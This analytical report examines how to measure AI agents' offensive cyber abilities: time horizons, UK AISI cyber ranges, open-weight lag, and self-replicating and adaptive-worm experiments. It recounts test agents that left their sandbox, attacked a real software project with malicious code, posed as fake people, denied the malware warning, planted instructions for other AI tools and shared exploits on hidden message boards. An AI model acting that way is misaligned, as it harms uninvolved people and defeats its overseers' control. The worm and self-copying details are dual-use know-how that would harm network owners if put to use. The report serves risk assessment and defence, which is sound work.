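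A funder could therefore use METR's software results to judge how fast attack skills are growing, but should not read "12 hours" as 12 hours of hacking. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas as different as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The horizon for talking a bank employee into making a transfer could fall anywhere in that range.

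### How reliable the agent has to be

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the attention that 50% horizons receive. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% a low bar and says that a graph built on it does not address reliable performance. The choice of threshold changes the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

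Those two numbers determine METR's curve for the model, with β at about 0.58. The curve then predicts the success rate for tasks of any other length. Multiplying that rate by the task's length gives the expert time that one attempt replaces on average.

| Length of task for an expert | Predicted success rate | Expert time replaced per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 22 minutes |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 2.4 hours |
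| 20 hours | 30% | 6 hours |

If briefing the agent and checking its work took half an hour per attempt, delegating the 27-minute tasks would waste time despite the high success rate. Each hour the person put in would replace almost five hours of expert work on the five-hour tasks and about 12 on the 20-hour tasks. By this calculation, someone who can check results quickly and try again would benefit from delegating jobs at which the agent usually fails. The 20-hour tasks are longer than those for which METR trusts its data, and they may well take longer to check, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

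Marcus's objection is much stronger when failures are dangerous. If one failed attempt in five ends the operation, as in an earlier example, the agent would eventually succeed at 95% of the short tasks, 83% of the five-hour ones and 68% of the longest. A spy with one target would want to know the 80% horizon, or preferably the 99% one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

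Retrying a failed task also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR's agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten independent attempts with a 50% chance each would almost guarantee a success, but with GPT-5's pattern, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds of the tasks. The simple formula for human time per success assumes independent attempts, so it underestimates the time needed by an attacker who keeps retrying a job the agent keeps failing, and overestimates it for one who has learned which jobs the agent always gets right, because those need very little checking.

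### Expert hours as a measure of attackers' labour

METR's human times are how long a task takes a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who already knows the work would often be much faster, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Records from inside AI companies suggest that this gap is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents in October 2026 succeeded at an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that needed two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those that needed four to eight. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such records with METR's results. He estimates that agents reach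 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while Mythos Preview had reached the same success rate on METR's tasks at about four hours.

An attack may resemble METR's tasks more than a researcher's daily work does. An intruder is usually new to the victim's network, and many steps of an attack have a clear test of success. METR found that agents score much worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when software checks the result, but attackers seldom need code that would pass a colleague's review.

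In other ways, METR's tasks are too easy. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin points out that, according to METR's own paper, very few of the tasks punish a mistake and none involves dealing with another agent. On a defended network, one mistake can expose the intruder and prompt the defenders to respond. UK AISI says that its time horizons don't show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems either.

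Horizons also leave out work that is large but not difficult. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many copies of an agent with a short horizon could therefore save a criminal group months of labour on such work.

Task length is also a poor measure of persistence, because an intrusion takes calendar time as well as expert hours. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. Much of that time may be spent waiting, which adds almost nothing to task length as METR measures it. A high score on 12-hour tasks is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent could keep watch for two weeks.

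The length of a task also doesn't show how hard it would be for a criminal to hire someone to do it. A gang that can't recruit a specialist may gain more from two hours of a specialist's work than from a week of routine programming. UK AISI also sorts its tasks by the experience they require. Of the 70 it used to compare open-weight and closed models, 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight call for ten years or more in the field. An early version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, even with a budget of 50 million tokens, while a later version never failed the six longest tasks with a budget of 2.5 million. These results come from different versions of the model, but they also measure different kinds of difficulty, expertise in the first case and length in the second.

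Measuring in money would solve part of this problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A version for hacking would include the cost of running the agent, which a measure in expert hours leaves out, but it would also need a price for criminal labour.

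Comparing attackers who have an agent with attackers who don't would avoid the conversion. UK AISI didn't make this comparison even in its hardest published test, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without help, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December.

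## Simulated attacks on whole networks

The two OpenAI models passed their December test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The testers give the agent an objective that a real intruder might have, such as control of a company's systems, and leave it to find a route from one machine to the next. Of all laboratory tests, this is the closest to a criminal handing an intrusion to an agent and waiting for the result.

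Most earlier hacking tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, which test one skill at a time. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and gave a poor picture of how defenders monitor a network. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle the individual steps of an attack well but fail when they have to put those steps in order, choose between branches or fix problems they caused themselves.

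An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time, like the one in the earlier ten-step example, would complete a chain of 32 steps in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. To complete the chain in 30% of attempts, it would need to get each step right about 96% of the time, and to complete it in 60%, a little over 98% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. These figures aren't estimates of any model's skill, because a real agent can retry a step within a run and some steps are much harder than others.

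### Two networks with a planted route

UK AISI's first two published ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

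In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

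OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI later put the figure at three. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their assessment (CAISI, 2026) also shows how much the best American models had improved by then.

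| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not really have been twice as good. The rise in the average number of steps, from 16 to 28.5 in about five months, is harder to attribute to chance because the average uses more of the information in each run.

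### How much labour a completed run would save

The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, the same as the earlier hypothetical job. If each attempt likewise needed two hours of a person's attention, delegating the attack to Kimi K3, which has a 10% success rate, would on average take as much human time as doing it by hand.

Two hours is probably too much for this job, though, because an attacker can tell within minutes whether the agent controls the network. If one hour of briefing covers every attempt and each check takes six minutes, Kimi K3 would need two hours of human attention per success, a tenth of the time the expert would spend.

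Unfinished runs would also be useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall, so the seven attempts that failed must have averaged about 18. A skilled person could take over from there, or get the agent past the obstacle and hand the work back. The steps vary in length, however, so completing 18 of the 32 doesn't necessarily mean doing 18/32 of the work.

A bigger budget would probably raise the scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and UK AISI expected it to go further with more tokens. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost only $85, compared with the $3,000 an expert would charge for 20 hours at $150 an hour.

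### A hardened network without a planted route

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy, the range that UK AISI described in December 2026, has no route through it that the designers put there for the agent to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login details. The testers told them to take administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

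Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although The Decoder had reported in the summer that Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones.

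GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Besides using known methods, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI hadn't seen this in any of its earlier ranges. This behaviour matters for delegation because someone who delegates an attack on an unfamiliar network can't tell the agent in advance what it will need to do.

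Testing on a single network can exaggerate the difference between two models, because one obstacle that only the better model can pass can make it succeed every time and the other fail every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on 226 challenges built from real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to eleven out of eleven.

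Several features made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended. A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and tidy, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on.

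Real networks aren't always harder to attack, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

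### If somebody were defending the network

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to detections. Haigh said the result gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The main gap in the ranges as a measure of delegated attacks is that they estimate how often an agent succeeds, but not how often a failed or clumsy action would end the operation. Suppose a defender had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An agent that otherwise succeeds 60% of the time would then finish about 31% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, it would finish about 12% of the time.

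Those percentages are invented, and UK AISI hasn't published results that would let anyone calculate real ones. Counting the alarms from old runs wouldn't help much, because agents that aren't penalised for setting off alarms may set off many more than they need to. A better test would tell the agent to stay hidden and let defenders respond.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) goes some way towards this with an openly available set of ranges that includes some defensive pressure. The agents in its tests left warning signs and triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to reveal intruders. They also missed less obvious ways in and performed inconsistently across repeated runs. That makes them poorly suited to a careful spying operation, at least as of June 2026. The models that later solved Zero Energy may be harder to detect, but nobody has published a test that would show this.

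RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that evaluations should include active defenders, and UK AISI has said it is adding them to its ranges. These tests may show that agents are easy to catch, or that they finish before defenders react. For example, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning could be too late to stop a five-hour attack.

Ranges also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network and don't test whether agents can break in. An attacker can sometimes break in by hand or buy access, so the omission matters less for a single attack than for a large campaign, in which agents would need to find a way into each company's network. UK AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network.

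### How far open-weight models lag behind

A closed model's range score, measured with the safeguards off, overstates what most criminals can get from it. An open-weight model's score is a much closer measure of what they can get, because its developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model.

For someone worried only about misuse, the best open-weight score may be the most useful result from the ranges. The lag between open-weight and closed models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before unmonitored attackers have the same ability. In July 2026, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

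GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of the longer plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a knowledgeable person could explain a missing technique in one message, but an agent that keeps losing track of the plan needs constant supervision.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a few weeks later. It averaged 17 steps, between Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, and Mythos Preview, announced a little over three months earlier. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused one of UK AISI's narrower tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

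The lag looks longer on the hardest technical work. CAISI also gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models turned about 20 of them into exploits that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 did this with none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more dependable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but with no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest suite. An agent that can follow a planted route through The Last Ones may therefore be some way from breaking into a network like Zero Energy, where it would have to develop its own techniques.

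Lower prices make open-weight models more attractive to attackers, but only if some of the runs succeed. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models of its time.

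Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. The forecast assumes that open-weight models' recent lag behind closed models will hold even after an unusually large jump by the closed models. If it does, the Zero Energy result gives defenders months of warning.

### The agents that left the test

Agents in the Zero Energy runs had no internet access. UK AISI had good reason for this after the July 2026 tests, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains how this happened.

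The institute was using seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. It had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the test, in about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It had searched the web for terms related to its task and found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a change containing malicious code to the project and invented people to vouch for it. A timeline from UK AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows how the agent responded when someone warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied it and prepared a supporting comment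 from a second fake account, to be posted a few minutes later so that it would look independent.

The agent also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and hid instructions intended for other people's AI coding tools. Another agent left public messages offering to work with any agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

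In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, which may have pushed it to look elsewhere. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside those limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. UK AISI had previously thought such an instruction unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

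### Two readings of the incident

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor and one of several researchers interviewed, compared the agents to older AI systems that found unexpected shortcuts to their goals. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. On this reading, talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who built agents to find exploits and then ran them in permissive or faulty environments. Mitchell sees a more immediate danger in people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

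Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems pursue goals deceptively. He was struck that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful. AI companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still haven't managed to, which suggested to him that the problem is hard. He also thought UK AISI's experiment was reasonable practice, but that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

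The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The comparison suits both readings, since a genie grants the wish, but in a way the wisher would never have chosen.

Mitchell's account explains well why the agents were in a position to attack anyone. Willison likewise found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. But this doesn't explain why models behaved so differently under similar conditions. Anthropic later replayed the incident from a chosen point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%.

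The replays began partway through the task, after the agent had already failed at other approaches, so the 83% figure isn't the chance that Mythos 5 will attack a stranger in an ordinary hacking test. But the gap between the models is good evidence that the choice depended on the model as well as the setup.

UK AISI's follow-up in October also tested the most innocent explanation for the attacks, that the agent thought everything around it was part of the exercise. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful but carried it out anyway. At other times it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated,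 but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

These results favour Hobbhahn's reading of what the agents did, though they don't show that the agents had any aim beyond finishing the task. Mitchell may still be right about which danger is nearer. An agent that will deceive a real person to solve a puzzle is also dangerous when used by someone who wants to deceive people.

The break-in at Hugging Face the same month is harder to blame on permissive testers, because OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. According to Scientific American, OpenAI researchers said that the agents had spent weeks using an internal software store as a message board to share exploits, login details and assignments. OpenAI deleted the board and rebuilt the system, but the agents recreated the board by another method. Ciaran Martin, who founded and led the NCSC, warned against treating the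 summer's incidents as the same kind of failure, though he said that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

### What a misuse-only reading of the score would miss

A range score records how often agents reach the objective. How an agent pursues the objective also affects its value to a criminal, so even someone interested only in misuse would be wrong to count the ten runs from July as ordinary attempts and look no further.

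The Mythos 5 agent attacked the wrong target, argued about it in public and set off a security alert, any of which could ruin a spy's operation. Testers could show this risk by reporting, next to the score, how often agents attacked something outside their assignment.

The score also doesn't measure who gets hurt. If a criminal sends an agent to attack one company and the agent, without being told to, gets in by compromising a software project that thousands of others use, the damage could be far greater than the criminal intended. This still counts as misuse, since a person chose a harmful goal, but an estimate of the damage based on the criminal's plans would be far too low.

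Runs can also affect one another. RAND saw one model exploit the progress a different model had made, which saved time and money, and in July agents picked up accounts left by earlier ones. This would help a criminal running many copies, but it is a nuisance for testers, because a success rate calculated from attempts that help each other doesn't show what a single agent could do alone. In July, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so a success may not even demonstrate the skill the testers wanted to measure.

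The testers are a harder case for the strict misuse-only view. UK AISI's staff had no harmful goal and were the kind of trusted users that rules against misuse are meant to allow, so blocking criminals would not have prevented the attack on the software project. A defender of the view can reply, as with Hugging Face, that no severe harm followed, but avoiding such harm in future depends on human reviewers continuing to catch these attempts as the agents improve.

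Results from newer models leave it unclear whether the behaviour will fade. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

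The same article reports that Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations after the incident and kept its latest model out of UK AISI's pre-release tests. Agents that can't be trusted to stay inside a range are therefore a problem even for people who care only about misuse, because those people may lose access to the scores they wanted.

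## Tests of self-copying and of acquiring resources

An attempt on a cyber range ends once the agent controls the network. In a self-copying test, the agent also has to install a working model on a machine it has broken into, and the copy may then have to attack another machine. Studies from May and June 2026 tested this whole sequence with open-weight models.

### Breaking in and leaving a copy behind

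Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, carried out the May study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes more than 1,000 runs, most on pairs of simulated servers. The agent started on one server and had to break into the other, which ran a website with a single planted flaw and no defences. One prompt told the agent to get in, collect the login details it found, and install a model and its scaffold. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

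The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
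| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 33% of its runs, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, never did. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% and 6% on later ones, which had different flaws.

The commercial models were told to install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copy themselves, because the weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers. The researchers put Qwen's weights on the starting machine for the agents to use. Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore its success rate at installing another company's model on request. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that the experiment tested whether models can self-replicate, not whether they are inclined to.

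As a test of rogue AI, the experiment skips the very hard step of getting a commercial model's weights away from its developer. A human attacker wouldn't need that step, because anyone can download Qwen's weights and type the instruction. Air and colleagues consider the dangers of people deliberately releasing such agents and of agents spreading on their own initiative, and acknowledge that rogue agents face additional barriers. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques.

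Breaking in and copying turned out to be quite different skills. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but got a copy running in only 6% of attempts, because it had trouble moving large files and setting up software. Nearly all of the improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 was in this ordinary technical work. Among the smaller Qwen models, the 35B version was better than the 27B at breaking in but worse at copying, so replication scores alone would understate its usefulness for theft.

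Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%, while Opus 4.6 still succeeds 72% of the time. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and rewording the request could get around the refusals.

Palisade then tried a longer chain, on four machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. The agent broke into a second machine, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the prompt. The copy then attacked the third machine. Three copies were running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. No person intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

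The chain shows that a copy can make further copies, but not how often this would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the single-step runs, three steps in a row without retries would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also configured each machine so that the agent could find its next target, whereas an agent in a real attack would have to search for one.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

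A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that instead uses a language model to study each machine and devise an attack for it. They withheld many design details to make the worm harder to reproduce.

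The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models. A machine with a suitable GPU can host a copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as internet-connected appliances, send their prompts to a machine that hosts the model. The worm can therefore spread to devices that cannot run the model themselves.

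The researchers released the worm 15 times into a simulated company network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Individual attacks often failed. In the 954 attempts that Guan and colleagues counted across all runs, the worm identified the right flaw 785 times, took control 346 times and installed a copy 306 times, or about once every three attempts. Most of the failed attacks used the right approach but contained faulty code. When one copy stopped trying to compromise a machine, another could attack it later with a different plan.

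Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm looked up published advisories and took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. The operator of a conventional worm would have to write and distribute an update to do the same. This is probably the best evidence in either study that an agent can take over work that malware authors have so far had to do themselves.

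The worm depended on a lot of expert human work, though. Guan and colleagues found that the small model made frequent errors when installing itself unaided, so they gave it tools built for the task. With these tools, it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had taken over. They also divided each attack into stages, wrote guidance for each stage, and kept the agent from starting a stage until it had finished the one before. An attacker would need a comparable scaffold, and the worm's success rate does not measure the ability to build one.

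The claim that the worm runs on stolen computing power also needs a qualification. In the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, because they didn't have enough to give each simulated network its own. They tested the theft of computing power separately, on machines with real GPUs, where the worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore demonstrated all the parts, but not a single worm running entirely on stolen computing power while it spread through the whole network.

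### What copying gives a human attacker

No AI company can cut off Guan and colleagues' worm, so even perfect safeguards on commercial models would not stop it. An open-weight model on one rented server is also outside any AI company's supervision, so an attacker doesn't need self-copying to escape that supervision. Copying helps the attacker when investigators find a server, because the operation doesn't depend on any single machine.

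It also changes how human time grows with the size of an attack. In the earlier formula, (b + c)/p, a person spends time briefing the agent and checking its work on every job. A worm's operator mostly works before the release. If building and launching the worm takes B hours and it takes over n machines, then

human time per machine = B / n.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the worm takes 2,000 hours to build and that an expert could break into each machine by hand in two hours. If the worm infected 20 machines, as in the experiment, it would take 100 hours of work per machine, far more than breaking in by hand. The two methods would take the same time at 1,000 machines, and at 100,000 the worm would take just over a minute per machine. Copying therefore suits attackers who want a great many victims, or who can get a finished worm from somebody else.

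Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each extra infection at zero, because the victims supply the computing power. But renting computing power isn't very expensive. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models, so each stolen GPU saves about $24 to $48 a day. Over thousands of machines, the savings are substantial. A smaller operation may benefit more from leaving no payment for investigators to trace.

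The most valuable benefit may be that the worm can survive a partial clean-up. If a company cleans nine out of ten infected machines, the worm on the tenth can attack the others again. The surviving copies also share stolen passwords and can switch to another GPU when one disappears. The worm's ability to survive a clean-up is inferred from its design. The 15 runs did not test it, because nobody removed any infections. A company that disconnected every machine at once and changed all its passwords might still get rid of the worm.

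Along with these benefits, the operator gets less control. During the experiments, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, in some cases to get past security controls on the machine. A criminal who released a similar worm could not be sure of predicting its behaviour or recalling it. The damage would still count as misuse, but perhaps nobody, including the criminal, could stop it. Tests of how well an agent spreads and survives are therefore useful to people who worry only about misuse, for much the same reason they are useful to people who worry about rogue AI.

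### Large files and scarce targets

A copy of the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, thousands of times the size of a conventional worm. Sending the copy takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed.

A transfer that large is easy to notice, and so is a new AI model running on a company's server. Both are harder to notice in organisations that routinely move and run such models, and these organisations often own the servers that can run them. Air and colleagues' agents also used several transfer methods, and some downloaded the weights from a public site instead of copying them from the previous machine. A defender who watched for only one method would have missed some copies.

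Suitable victims are probably a bigger obstacle. Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new machines each copy infects before someone removes it. Suppose that a copy tries a machines, that a fraction v of them are both vulnerable and able to host a copy, and that it succeeds on those with probability p. On average, each copy then produces

R = a × v × p

new copies. The worm spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below it.

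Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that tried one machine an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. With a one-in-three success rate on suitable machines, R would exceed 1 only if more than one machine in 80 was suitable. In Palisade's experiment every target was suitable, but few servers on the open internet have the necessary GPU, and fewer still are also easy to break into. The threshold would be lower for an agent that could rule out unsuitable machines within seconds.

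Palisade has published a simulator that projects how far agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. Its projections can't be much more reliable than that assumption. Air and colleagues themselves think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, and they didn't test that step.

Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoids the shortage of GPUs because it can use machines that don't have one. But all 33 machines in the test network had a planted flaw, every machine could reach every other, and no antivirus or other active defence was running. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of them. A real company would have far fewer vulnerable machines and might notice the attack in that time.

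The growth was also roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas a worm whose copies all spread equally well should accelerate. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show acceleration, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. It is still a reason to be cautious about projections that assume every new copy speeds up the attack by the same amount.

The worm also did not try to hide, because the researchers had deliberately left out features that would help it do so. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the results as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that defenders could still block the worm by dividing up the network, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching flaws.

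### Cheap devices instead of data centres

A worm that could run its model on household devices could spread to many more machines. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this idea at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They concluded in October that small models might be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

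Small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, and none managed to spread by itself. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, completed a simplified sequence. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and was installing a much smaller model. The simplified tests also removed some of the security steps, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. These tests show that a large model can direct the spread of a small one, which is useful to an attacker who has somewhere to run the large model.

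Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Self-copying would still be slow. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that setting up a model on a new host would take between 28 and 150 hours at the speed of the television boxes, depending on the model. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

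Slow copying can still produce many copies if nothing interrupts it. A population that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to more than two million in about nine weeks. But the worm would have to keep finding vulnerable devices throughout, and a manufacturer or internet provider would have weeks to react.

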